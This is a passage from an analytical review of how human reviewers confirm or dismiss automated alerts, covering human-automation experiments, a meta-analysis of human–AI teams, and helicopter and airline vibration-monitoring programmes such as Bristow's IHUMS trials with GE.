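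These warnings were graded by urgency, not by confidence that the warning was correct. A warning about a slow collision several seconds away may be certain but not urgent, while a warning that a child is about to run into the road may be urgent but uncertain. The red and amber scheme that EASA proposed for helicopters also ranks alerts by how soon staff must act, so an amber alert could be more likely to be right than a red one. The driving results are encouraging for graded displays in general, but they are weak evidence about displays of confidence.

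### Students, short sessions and frequent faults

Most of these experiments used students, who had little training in the task and nothing serious to lose. This matters less for findings about basic limits of attention than for findings about expert judgement. Kunar cites a study in which trained readers at a working clinic missed, about 30% of the time, a cancer that researchers had added to their caseload, so the low-prevalence effect is probably not confined to beginners. But an experienced engineer may recognise a loose sensor where a student would see a fault, and so could dismiss false alerts without becoming careless about true ones.

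Short experiments cannot show how trust develops over years. Participants in many experiments also find out within seconds whether an alert was correct. A maintenance engineer may wait weeks for a workshop report, and usually learns nothing about a dismissed alert. A habit that fades by the third alert in a simulator could last much longer without such quick feedback.

The fault rate is the hardest condition to reproduce. Kunar's participants needed about two hours to judge 1,000 images. At a base rate of 0.2%, showing each person 20 faults would take 10,000 images and about 20 hours per condition. Researchers therefore use rates of 4%, 10% or 50%, and someone who expects a fault every few minutes is likely to stay more alert than someone who sees one a year. For this reason, Song and Wolfe expect responses on real roads to be slower than those they measured. They also note that people in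 a psychology experiment may distrust the alerts more than drivers who have chosen to use a warning system, so not every difference from real driving makes the results too optimistic.

Participants also usually had to answer at once. In a hangar, someone who doesn't act on an alert right away might have decided to gather more evidence, but experimenters would record that as ignoring the alert.

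## Experiments on whether the pair beats its better member

The claim that people and machines work better together can mean that the pair beats the person alone, that it beats the machine alone, or that it comes close to the best result two partners of their ability could achieve. A pair can beat the person alone even if the inspector just copies a good machine and adds nothing. An operator deciding whether to keep a human check therefore needs evidence that the pair beats the machine alone.

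### A good aid and a poor one

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) measured all of these with 80 students in a simulated quality-control task, reported in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Each picture showed vertical bars. Their average length differed between faulty and intact products, but the ranges overlapped. Half of the products were faulty. Students gained ten points for a correct decision and lost ten for a wrong one, and each point was a ticket in a cash lottery.

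The students first judged 60 products unaided, with an average d′ of 1.8. They then judged 200 products with an aid that showed a red or green cue one second after the picture appeared. For half of the students the aid was right 90% of the time (a d′ of 2.6), and for the rest it was right 70% of the time (a d′ of 1.05). Half of each group learnt after every decision whether they had been right. The last column of the table gives the best possible result under the contingent-criterion model, assuming the aid's errors were independent of the students'.

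| Aid's d′ | Feedback | Person alone | Pair | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | Yes | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 2.6 | No | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 1.05 | Yes | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1.05 | No | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

With the good aid and feedback, the students clearly improved on their unaided work but did no better than the aid. Without feedback, they did not improve significantly. If false alarms and misses were equally common, a d′ of 1.8 would mean about 18 errors in 100 products and a d′ of 2.0 about 16, while copying the aid would have led to about 10. The poor aid made students worse, at about 21 errors in 100.

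Everyone had received feedback during training, including on 80 products judged with the aid, but that was not enough for the students who then had to work without feedback. Maintenance reviewers usually get no feedback on the alerts they dismiss either.

Students trusted the poor aid less than they trusted themselves, yet still let it influence them, and their self-confidence did not predict how much they used either aid. Wiczorek and Meyer had expected students to compare their trust in the aid with their confidence in themselves and follow whichever was higher. They suggest instead that people treat the arrangement as teamwork and feel they should both contribute something themselves and accept some of their partner's advice, whether or not either helps. They cite a study of advice between people that found a similar pattern. Experts accepted about 20% of the advice they got from novices,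 and even novices accepted no more than 40% of the advice they received.

This may not be the whole explanation. Under the contingent-criterion model, the best way to use the good aid was to lower the cutoff for rejecting a product by 1.2 standard deviations after a red cue and raise it by the same amount after a green one. Students with feedback shifted it by 1.1 and 1.2, respectively. For the poor aid, the best shift was about 0.5 in each direction, and students with feedback shifted their cutoffs by 0.6 and 0.5. On average, both groups gave the aid about the right weight but still fell well short of the best possible result. They may have looked at the bars less carefully when they had a cue, or applied their cutoffs inconsistently. They could also have been tired, because the aided work always came second and lasted longer.

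### The better the aid, the larger the shortfall

Bartlett and McCarley asked participants whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, and gave them a better aid, which was right 93% of the time. They compared the results with seven statistical models of how two partners might combine their judgements, including an ideal combination and the contingent-criterion model. Participants' performance came closest to the two least efficient models, whether the aid showed only its verdict or also a confidence rating. This weakens the case that graded alerts will help reviewers use a detector well.

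The conference abstract *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes a similar experiment in which the aid had a d′ of 3 and gave an estimate of its certainty with every verdict. The human-aid pairs again came close to the least efficient models. They also combined their judgements much less efficiently than pairs of people did, so combining two opinions is not the only difficulty.

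*Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested when people using an aid fall furthest short of the best possible result. Its 127 participants did a detection task with and without an aid, and the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty varied between groups. Every group fell short, but the shortfall was largest with the most reliable aid and with the hardest task, where people had the most to gain from following the aid. People did not increase their dependence on the aid enough when it was more reliable or the task was harder.

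Douer and Meyer's weaker students made the same mistake with the better of their two machines. Because of this mistake, when an operator buys a better detector and keeps the same reviewers, the pair's results may improve, but by less than the detector's. Reviewers who helped slightly with the old detector may make the results worse than the new detector would achieve alone.

Showing people how sure the machine is can backfire. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Participants saw the verdict and confidence of a supposed AI system, whose overall accuracy was 54% for one group and 89% for the other. They followed the more accurate system more closely, but departed further from the system's verdicts when it was more confident, especially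 when it classified an account as a lie. Their involvement either worsened the machine's results or made no difference.

Part of this may be specific to lie detection, since people generally assume honesty and an accusation has social consequences. Engineers have no such reasons to avoid reporting a gearbox fault, although grounding a helicopter has its own drawbacks. Loconte and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a machine alone classified 69% of statements correctly, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule its verdicts.

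### Catching the machine's mistakes

A reviewer who uses a good machine well will let most of its errors through, although people often justify a human check by saying that the reviewer will catch them. In Wiczorek and Meyer's task, a student with perfectly placed cutoffs would have corrected only 37% of the good aid's mistakes, while the same student working unaided would have judged about 81% of the products the aid got wrong correctly. The student using the aid gains by rarely overruling it when it is right. In 100 products, this ideal student would correct nearly four of the aid's ten errors and add between one and two new ones.

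*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on human judgement and AI, cites an experiment by Dratsch and others on reading mammograms. When suggestions presented as an AI system's were wrong, radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. More experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell.

In a face recognition experiment, reviewers judged the machine's mistakes without knowing its result. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, used four commercial algorithms that score how alike two photographs are and report a match when the score passes a threshold. From almost nine million comparisons, they picked pairs of different people whom each algorithm would wrongly match. They grouped these false matches by the strictest threshold each would pass. Thresholds in the lowest group would wrongly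 match between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people, and those in the highest between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

The 801 reviewers had no training in comparing faces. Each judged nine false matches and three true ones.

| Pairs shown | Reviewers judged them to be the same person | Reviewers' d′ |
|---|---|---|
| False matches, lowest band | 8.5% | 1.8 |
| False matches, highest band | 21% | 1.2 |
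| True matches | 67% | – |

Edakoth and colleagues' figures show that detection fell from about 91% to 79% at the strictest setting, while the share of false matches getting past the reviewers more than doubled. In their discussion, they incorrectly write that detection fell by more than half.

The same thing should happen with alerts that pass a high threshold. Raising the threshold leaves only the false alerts that look most like real faults, and a reviewer who judges by similar signs will also find these the hardest to recognize as false. An operator who measures reviewers' accuracy and then raises the threshold should expect them to dismiss a smaller share of the false alerts than before.

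The higher threshold can still leave fewer false matches after review, even though reviewers wrongly accept a larger share of the ones they see. Suppose an algorithm makes ten million comparisons of different people. At a threshold that lets through one in 1,000, it produces 10,000 false matches, and at their measured rates the reviewers would wrongly accept about 880. At one in 100,000, it produces 100, and the reviewers would wrongly accept about 21.

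A stricter threshold also removed false matches while losing a smaller share of true matches than the reviewers did. Making the threshold ten times stricter removes 90% of false matches, and the algorithms still recognised at least 99% of true matches at every setting tested. The reviewers rejected a third of the true matches they saw. This comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because the true pairs were among the least alike that the algorithms had accepted, and the experimenters counted "I am not sure" as a rejection. Since three-quarters of the pairs were false matches, reviewers may also have learnt to expect the two photos to show different people.

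Reviewers' performance also depended on which algorithm produced the false matches. In the highest band, their d′ ranged from 1.06 with one algorithm's false matches to 1.44 with another's, although the algorithms themselves performed about equally well. Two vibration detectors with the same hit and false-alarm rates could likewise differ in how easily an engineer can recognize their false alerts, and a buyer would discover this only by testing them with reviewers.

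The reviewers in Edakoth and colleagues' study had only two photographs to judge from, but a maintenance engineer can often gather new evidence, which could reveal that even a convincing alert is false.

### Looking without seeing

A reviewer who works after a machine may also put in less effort, particularly when the machine is usually right. Psychologists use the term "social loafing" for people trying less hard in a team than they would alone. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) looked for this effect in an inspection task modelled on electronics manufacturing.

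The 42 students in the analysis searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. Half worked alone, and the others received the boards after a robot arm had apparently inspected them and marked the defects. The images were blurred except in a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each board a student had looked at and for how long. The robot's marks were perfect for the first 240 images, but it missed five of the 24 defects in the last 80.

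Students who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of these five defects, while those who worked after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of each board, spent about the same time on it and reported trying equally hard. Cymek and colleagues conclude that students who worked after the robot still searched the boards but paid less attention to what they uncovered. They compare this with pilots who looked at the autopilot's mode on a cockpit display and did not notice that the mode was wrong.

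The result needs replication because the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would narrowly miss the usual 5% level. If the effect is real, a manager who checks only the time spent on each item would not detect it.

Even so, this pair beat its better member, at least in finding defects. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects (95%), students alone found about 80%, and the robot and a student together found about 94 of the 96. The students' loss of attention roughly doubled the number of defects that both missed, from 0.8 to 1.7, but the second search still helped. This depended on the students searching whole boards. Under serial confirmation, they would have looked only at the robot's marks and found none of the five defects it had missed.

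Checking after another person has similar effects, which seem to depend on what else the checker has to do. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), participants searched simulated mammograms for a hidden letter. Second inspectors saw marks they believed a colleague had made. The marks were accurate but stopped appearing in the last quarter of the task. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. In the last quarter, they found 3.1 of nine targets, almost as many as the 3.2 found by people working alone. They also raised fewer false alarms than either other group.

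Effort had fallen much further in an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, in which participants also had to run two other tasks. In another study she cites, people who proofread a document after a very reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but not when the colleague was less reliable. An engineer who reviews an accurate detector's output while busy with other tasks faces both risk factors.

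In a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites, recruiters who had the better AI read job applications less carefully and performed worse than those who had a deliberately imperfect one. Improving the AI therefore made the pair perform worse, instead of just helping less than it should have.

### Keeping the judgements apart

Hiding the machine's verdict from the person is one way to avoid misplaced trust and reduced effort. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined such a rule in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and a machine judge the same case independently. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't.

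Berger and colleagues applied the rule to six existing sets of human and machine judgements: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasts, one on fake videos and one on whether offenders would be arrested again. In all six, the rule was more accurate than a majority vote among three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points. It also needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, because it used a second person only when the first disagreed with the machine. But the machine alone was more accurate than the rule in all six sets.

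The rule overturns the machine only when both people disagree with it. It therefore improves on the machine only if two people who both disagree with it are right more often than they are wrong. If everyone's errors are independent, that happens when:

machine's accuracy < h² / [h² + (1 − h)²]

Here h is one person's accuracy. Two people who are each right 80% of the time should be able to improve on any machine that is right less than 94% of the time. With a machine that is right 90% of the time, the rule would reach 92.8% accuracy.

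In the six datasets, two people who agreed against the machine were wrong more often than right, mainly because people tend to make the same mistakes. In five of the six, people's decisions were more closely correlated with other people's than with the machine's. When Berger and colleagues put the measured correlations into their model, it correctly predicted that the rule would beat the human vote and lose to the machine in every dataset.

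A second reviewer with the same training who looks at the same chart may therefore add little protection against a wrong dismissal. The rule also requires someone to judge every item before the machine's answer is known, which is practical for weld X-rays but not for a helicopter fleet's vibration data. The study measured accuracy, which weights a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, so an operator who cares far more about misses might rank the options differently.

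### The average over hundreds of results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI system alone and the two together. The meta-analysis reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation.

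| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, pairs did better than the person alone but worse than the better partner alone. The last two rows show that the result depended on which partner was better. Pairs outperformed both partners when the person was better than the machine, but did worse than the machine alone when the machine was better.

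Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the difference. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust the machine only if they are good at the task themselves.

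Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. Results were worse when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as they do when confirming an alert, than when they did creative tasks such as writing.

Results varied widely around the average from one experiment to another, and the meta-analysis could not explain most of this variation. The comparison with the better partner is also slightly biased against the pair. When two partners perform about equally well, chance helps determine which one scores higher in a given experiment, and that score tends to overstate the partner's ability.

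Later papers have questioned how far the result generalises. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) asks whether the usual experimental design partly explains the result, because people need to learn from outcomes when to rely on themselves and when to rely on the machine. Wiczorek and Meyer's results only partly support this, since feedback brought the pair roughly level with the good aid but not above it, and did not help with the poor aid.

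In the same group's much larger follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), pairs beat people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 results. Only 171 of those results included a measurement of the AI working alone, and in those the pair still fell short of its better member by 0.35. Most of this research can therefore support only the claim that the AI helps the person.

These averages mostly describe systems in which the person made the final decision on each case after seeing the AI's input, not serial confirmation. More than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed worked this way. Only three of the 106 experiments gave person and machine separate parts of the task in advance. Their average was 0.22, but the 95% confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to establish whether dividing the work this way is better.

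## Aviation systems in service

Helicopter operators have divided monitoring between software and people for more than thirty years. Their experience comes from gearboxes in service, with real fault rates, and from reviewers who have other work to do. The software has raised many alerts in that time, but operators seldom learn which were right.

### From the aircraft to the analyst

Early designers of helicopter monitoring equipment wanted results as soon as the aircraft landed. In a trial that ended in 1991, British International Helicopters flew two Sikorsky S-61Ns from Shetland with equipment that analysed vibration in cruising flight and compared each component's readings with thresholds. After landing, ground crew copied the results to a portable unit and could see the state of the transmission at once. *Helicopter Health Monitoring* (1993), the company's report on the trial and a CAA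 paper, lists this immediate "go/no go" indication as one of two ways the technology could improve safety.

Bristow Helicopters flew Super Pumas in support of the North Sea oil industry. By 2006, its flight data went to a ground station, where a system called IHUMS raised alerts and a specialist engineer reviewed them. IHUMS calculated its alert thresholds from a limited number of readings. According to the CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012), staff normally reset these thresholds after investigating an alert.

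Resetting clears the alert, but it can also suppress later alerts about the same fault. If an alert about a damaged gearbox is wrongly dismissed and the readings stay high, the new threshold will be high as well, and only a further rise will trigger another alert.

A fault in the monitoring equipment and a fault in the gearbox can produce the same readings, but an engineer who doubts an alert can often tell them apart with a simple swap. Swapping the left and right vibration sensors shows whether an abnormal reading follows the sensor or stays with the gearbox. When Bristow suspected a faulty data-processing unit, staff moved it to another helicopter, and the alerts moved with it.

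If the cause remains unclear, the operator can put the part under close monitoring. For most of November 2006, IHUMS flagged one of Bristow's accessory gearboxes, which drive equipment such as hydraulic pumps. The readings then fell without any repair, and staff ended the close monitoring. Other cases end in removal. Bristow Group's *Predictive Analytics Ensure Safe Operations for Bristow Fleet*, an account of the company's own successes, describes a line engineer telling the HUMS specialist about a rising trend, which led to a recommendation to replace an auxiliary gearbox.

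### Four thousand hours without a test of detection

The S-61N trial was one of two that the CAA commissioned in the late 1980s. In the other, Bristow equipped two Super Pumas at a time. The CAA's review of both trials, *Helicopter Health Monitoring* (1993), gives 1,887 monitored flight hours for the S-61Ns and 2,091 for the Super Pumas. The trials tested whether the equipment would work reliably in North Sea conditions and fit into normal maintenance. The CAA did not use them to assess how well the equipment identified defects, and commissioned tests on deliberately damaged gearboxes for that purpose.

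Each trial typically occupied three to five full-time staff and took three years instead of the planned two. This suggests how much human work an automatic alert can require before anyone can rely on it. Much of the effort went into developing the equipment, so it does not show how much work routine monitoring takes.

Operators began fitting production systems to the North Sea fleet in the early 1990s. The CAA believes this contributed significantly to a fall in accidents caused by technical failures. That is plausible, but there was no comparison group to separate the effect of the alerts from that of better parts or maintenance.

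### The crack that raised no alert

In 2002, staff removed a Super Puma's main gearbox after a warning of metal in the oil. They found a large crack in one of the gears, the bevel pinion. This kind of crack normally sheds no metal, and the warning came only because a second crack happened to release a fragment. Some vibration indicators had been changing, but IHUMS had raised no alert for its reviewer to confirm.

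A person browsing the charts might have missed the crack too. Upward and downward trends were common in healthy gearboxes, and no single indicator on the cracked one stood out clearly from the rest of the fleet. The CAA therefore paid GE Aviation to develop software that looked for unusual combinations of readings. The work ran from 2004 to 2009, before today's machine-learning systems, but it is documented in unusual detail for such software in service.

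For most components, GE's main models combined eight indicators into one score that measured how well new readings fitted past experience. Other models used different indicators or tested for trends. The software raised an alert when three of the last four scores crossed the threshold.

The models had to learn from data that contained unidentified faults, because sensor faults had gone unnoticed and workshops seldom told operators what they had found in removed gearboxes. GE's software therefore discarded the parts of the model that seemed least typical of the fleet. It would normally discard 1% or 2%, but GE chose 8% for Bristow's data because instrument problems were so common. The software treats faults as normal if too little is discarded, but discarding too much may cause alerts on healthy but unusual gearboxes.

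When run on stored data, the software flagged the cracked pinion about 40 hours before the gearbox came off, which would have been a useful warning. But the crack was one of the main reasons for the research, so the engineers knew from the start which fault their software had to find.

### Three thousand alerts on the North Sea

Bristow then used the software on its working fleet, which had 15 Super Pumas at the start of the programme. Each night, the data went from Aberdeen to GE's server in Southampton. IHUMS continued to raise its own alerts, so the two systems' alerts could be compared.

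| | June–November 2006 | January–December 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Flight hours | 9,951 | 11,096 |
| IHUMS alerts | 1,381 | 1,749 |
| New system's alerts | 1,484 | 1,509 |
| New system's alerts with a stricter threshold | – | 587 |

Both systems raised roughly one alert for every seven flight hours. The 2008 figure for IHUMS may overstate how many alerts its users saw, because it does not account for an optional filter that showed only persistent alerts.

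In 2006 the new system averaged 42 alerts for each of the 35 component analyses it ran across the fleet, and IHUMS averaged 43 for each of its 32. One lasting problem can trigger many alerts, and a small number of aircraft produced most of them, so these averages don't necessarily mean that problems were widespread. The CAA takes this concentration as evidence that the alerts were not random. That seems right, but a healthy gearbox that always runs rough would also trigger repeated alerts.

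The trial report describes 30 cases chosen to illustrate the new system's performance, half from 2006 and half from 2007 and 2008. It does not give the share of alerts that came from real defects.

| What happened | 2006 | 2007 and 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new system flagged a suspected fault | 6 | 1 |
| Both systems flagged it | 4 | 9 |
| Only IHUMS flagged it | 1 | 0 |
| IHUMS gave a false or premature alert | 1 | 1 |
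| The new system gave a false or premature alert | 2 | 1 |
| Nobody could explain the readings | 2 | 4 |

One case in each column appears in two rows. A hit rate calculated from this table would be misleading, because the cases were not a random sample and a fault that neither system flagged was unlikely to appear. Both systems also used the same vibration indicators, so a comparison between them would be unlikely to reveal damage that IHUMS could not detect, such as bearing damage on the main rotor mast.

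### What counted as a fault

In most of the 2006 cases, nobody could confirm a specific fault. The trial therefore counted an alert as correct if Bristow decided that maintenance was necessary and the readings returned to normal afterwards. Bristow's decision is the reviewer's own verdict, and the return to normal is weak evidence of a fault because maintenance can change the vibration even if it fixes no fault.

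Vibration readings that return to normal after maintenance can be misleading. Technicians balance a helicopter's rotor by adjusting it until the vibration falls, and the CAA's *HUMS Extension to Rotor Health Monitoring* (2008) warns that these adjustments can mask a dangerous fault. Normal readings could then lead to a real alert being recorded as resolved while the fault remained.

Workshop inspections could have settled many of the doubtful cases, but Bristow obtained no reports on the parts it rejected for unusual vibration or metal in the oil during the two trials. One left accessory gearbox had been in continuous alert on the new system since March 2007, while IHUMS had raised no alert. Work on the sensor in February 2008 did not stop a rising trend, and Bristow removed the gearbox in March. The readings then returned to normal. Bristow sent the gearbox and its data to the manufacturer,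 Eurocopter, but had not heard back by the end of the trial. Without a report, Bristow could not tell whether the new system had given a year's warning of real damage or the gearbox had been sound.

The claim that the new system gave earlier alerts is uncertain for the same reason. The system began flagging gears in another left accessory gearbox in October 2007, a year before IHUMS did. In December 2008, staff removed the main gearbox and both its accessory gearboxes because of metal in the oil. Again they received no report on where the metal came from, so nobody knows whether the early alert concerned the same problem.

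Physical evidence supported a few of the alerts. One alert on a tail rotor cleared after staff replaced worn bearings in the links that adjust the blades. In another case, staff found a worn bearing mount near an input shaft that both systems had flagged. When Bristow replaced an oil-cooler fan in 2006, the fan and its bearings had no defects, but the fan showed signs of rubbing against its casing, perhaps because a securing band was too tight. A workshop that tested only the fan could have reported no fault found, even though the alert had correctly indicated a problem.

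The new system missed one known fault, damage to three tail-rotor hinge bearings that inspectors found after IHUMS had flagged a single vibration indicator. GE's score responded, but not enough to cross the threshold. The change in one indicator may have had too little effect in a model that combined eight. Other aircraft had suffered similar damage after a change of grease, so the software may also have learnt to treat some of this damage as normal. GE added models that used only two shaft indicators, and these clearly flagged the stored readings.

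This was a sensible repair, but the new models then passed a test on the same failure that the repair had used. The CAA later had GE try anomaly detection on past tail-rotor failures, a back-test with the limits already described.

### When the monitoring equipment is at fault

The new system flagged ten suspected faults among the 2006 cases, and seven were in the monitoring equipment itself. IHUMS missed five of these. Finding such faults is useful because a broken sensor may hide a cracked gear, but someone who expects an alert to mean gearbox damage would call all seven false alarms. Before comparing predictive values, a buyer therefore needs to know whether the supplier counts detected sensor faults as successes.

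Confusing instrument faults with mechanical faults can lead to unnecessary work. On one helicopter that had real tail-rotor faults, a sensor cable also began to short-circuit. Staff did some needless work on the tail rotor before they found the cable fault. The CAA thinks they might have recognised the problem sooner if they had known that such erratic, extremely high readings pointed to an instrument fault.

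Human review also did not prevent at least one doubtful removal. In April 2007, a brief spike in the data triggered IHUMS alerts, and Bristow removed an accessory gearbox even though its readings had returned to normal. The new system had not flagged the spike. The trial report suggests the gearbox might have lasted until a replacement planned for June, although there was no workshop report to confirm this.

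### Who has time to look?

In 2006, Bristow's staff logged in to GE's server to check the alerts, which averaged about eight a day. In 2008, GE's analysts checked the alerts first and sent a daily report on those that needed attention. GE offered this service because some operators had few skilled staff and already had several monitoring systems to look after. The average also fell to about four alerts a day, partly because the fleet was flying less.

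The service reduced Bristow's workload, but it added another confirmation stage at which real alerts could be wrongly dismissed. If GE's analysts and Bristow's engineer each passed 90% of real alerts, and their mistakes were independent, only 81% would get through both. Bristow provided some protection against this by giving GE's analysts access to maintenance records, so they could see, for instance, that a change in vibration followed a gearbox replacement. The trials did not compare results with and without the extra stage.

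Reviewers also needed to know why the software had raised an alert. For 2008, GE added a measure of how much each indicator had contributed. This could help with a case like the cracked pinion, where several indicators changed at once. But an input shaft stayed in alert for a long time although none of its indicators looked abnormal, and Bristow could not tell why from the explanations available to it. Using a different measure that it had kept for internal use, GE found that two indicators that normally moved together no longer did so. GE decided that no action was necessary, but Bristow's engineer could not have made an informed decision from the display alone.

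The explanations also took time to read, since the different models could produce 24 charts. GE made mock-ups of a single summary display with an overall rating of the alert's significance. The rating depended partly on rarity, because sensor faults were common and serious gearbox faults were not. This would help reviewers find an unusual crack among familiar electrical problems. But using rarity could be dangerous when a defect affects much of the fleet, such as the bearing damage after the change of grease, because a common defect would look less significant.

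A simpler option was to raise the threshold. GE calculated that a stricter setting would have cut the 2008 alerts by 61% while still flagging 14 of the 15 cases from 2007 and 2008. The one it would have missed was a short rise in vibration from an oil-cooler fan. But the other 14 include the new system's false or premature alert and all four cases that nobody could explain. The calculation is therefore good evidence that the stricter setting would reduce workload, but it is little help in estimating how many real faults would be missed.

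### How an airline alert begins and ends

Airlines have a wider choice of data than Bristow did, and their choice affects how long a reviewer has to respond. Sindewald and colleagues describe four main sources for Boeing aircraft.

| Source | Detail | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots sent by satellite | Usually the fewest measurements | Alerts in near real time |
| Newer onboard monitoring, as on the 737 MAX | Selected measurements at high resolution | Alerts in near real time |
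| Full-flight recordings | Typically one reading a second | Research, and alerts hours or days later |
| Flight-test recordings | Up to 100 readings a second | Learning what normal operation looks like |

Boeing's engineers recommend using the most detailed recordings to develop an alert, then moving it on board the aircraft. Running the alert on board saves time when a fault is growing, but it can make mistakes in the alert harder to correct. The newer onboard system can receive a revised alert wirelessly in days or weeks, while older systems need a more laborious software update. An airline with older aircraft may therefore have to keep a badly chosen threshold for longer.

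Before releasing an alert, the team studies the failure, sets a minimum performance level based on costs, and tests the alert on live data. The live trial matters because engineers who already know which valves failed can easily see warning signs in old recordings. It also shows whether the people who will receive the alert can use it.

Sindewald and colleagues allow a "burn-in" period after an alert is released before they judge its performance, because airlines may need time to understand the alert and may not act on it at first. During this period, Boeing can compare the alert rate (alerts per flight across the fleet) with the rate it expected. The utilisation rate is the number of alerts per flight that airlines act on. If an alert appears 100 times in 100,000 flights and airlines act on 60 of them, the alert rate is 1 in 1,000 flights and the utilisation rate is 0.6 in 1,000.

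Once the alert rate and the share of alerts that airlines act on have both settled, the team can measure whether the alert prevents failures. If either rate later falls markedly, the team should review the alert, and comparing the two rates helps narrow down the cause. If alerts become rarer but airlines act on the same share of them, the fault may have become less common or the detector less sensitive. If the number of alerts stays the same but airlines act on fewer, staff may have stopped trusting them or run out of spare parts.

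Boeing may retire an alert that still performs poorly after its trial period, or one that a design change has made unnecessary. An alert can also become obsolete when better onboard monitoring replaces it or when the software it depends on is no longer available. Airline staff who receive too many useless alerts may lose confidence in the rest.

Messages about the 737 MAX cooling-air valve had become one of the main causes of disrupted schedules for the worldwide fleet. So many valves needed the supplier's modification that the transition has taken years. If Boeing had suppressed an airline's alerts for torn seals in the valve, and the airline later fitted an unmodified valve from its stores, a torn seal could go unflagged.

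Airlines have since asked for an alert for the modified valve. Its failures are harder to detect because engineers have fewer of them to learn from and how it fails is less clear. Boeing expects to need motor current measurements that the aircraft does not yet send to its recorder.

### Why acceptance is cheap to count

Boeing's workflow already distinguishes alerts that airlines accept, complete, reject or let expire, so ranking alerts by response requires no workshop reports or logbook searches.

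Ranking alerts by utilisation, the share that airlines act on, can put a worse alert first. Suppose two alerts each appear 100 times. The first recommends replacing a small valve overnight. Airlines do so 80 times, but only 30 of the replaced valves are faulty. The second recommends taking an aircraft out of service to open an engine. Airlines act on it 20 times and find 18 faults. The first alert has four times the utilisation, but only 38% of the actions taken on it were justified, compared with 90% for the second.

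The second figure is also incomplete, because nobody knows how many of the 80 alerts that airlines did not act on were real. A 90% success rate calculated this way would cover only the alerts that airline staff had already selected. A proper comparison would require the outcomes of rejected and expired alerts.

Sindewald and colleagues recognise that engagement can be misleading. Data may drop out, parts may be unavailable, and an alert may duplicate another that the airline already uses. An alert that is valuable to an engineer planning next month's maintenance may be useless to a controller trying to dispatch an aircraft tonight. The paper gives no precision or recall results for any alert and leaves quantitative evidence to future work. It is therefore a guide to managing alerts and does not measure how well airline staff confirm them.

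### Controllers and false conflict alerts

Air traffic controllers have to respond much faster than maintenance staff, but they also find out sooner whether an alert was right. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the cry-wolf effect in recordings from American control centres. They examined 495 alerts that two aircraft were coming too close together and classified 45% as false.

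Air traffic control centres with more false alerts also had more alerts to which controllers did not respond. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. A count of unanswered alerts alone would have made their behaviour look much worse than it was.

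These results are a useful correction to laboratory experiments in which people have little except the alert to guide them. A controller is watching the aircraft on a screen and can judge many conflicts without help. More than half the alerts were also true, compared with 3% in the 10,000-check example. A maintenance engineer who sees only flagged components, and rarely learns what was wrong with them, could still develop the habit that these controllers avoided.

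### What the rules ask of the person

EASA's certification rule for vibration monitoring on large helicopters, CS-29.1465, dates from late 2012. The consultancy Aerossurance wrote in late 2014 that the rule applies when a manufacturer requests approval for a system, when an operating rule requires one, or when the helicopter's design relies on monitoring to protect against a failure. The equivalent American regulations had no such provision at that time.

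In July 2015, EASA issued non-binding guidance on prioritising alerts. The draft's red and amber levels differ in what happens if nobody reviews the alert. A helicopter with an unread red alert should stay on the ground, so failing to review it reduces flying time. With an amber alert, the helicopter can continue to fly once maintenance staff know about the problem, so safety depends more on their judgement. The designer has to choose the level before anyone knows how quickly a particular fault will grow.

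The FAA's guidance on helicopter monitoring, a section of an advisory circular known as MG-15, dates from 1999. In 2014, the agency's research focused on recording how crews used their helicopters and calculating how much life remained in each part. The agency was also assessing two manufacturers' proposals for maintenance "credit", which means using monitoring to justify a change in scheduled maintenance. An operator that replaces an inspection with monitoring loses a chance to find faults that the software or its reviewer has missed.

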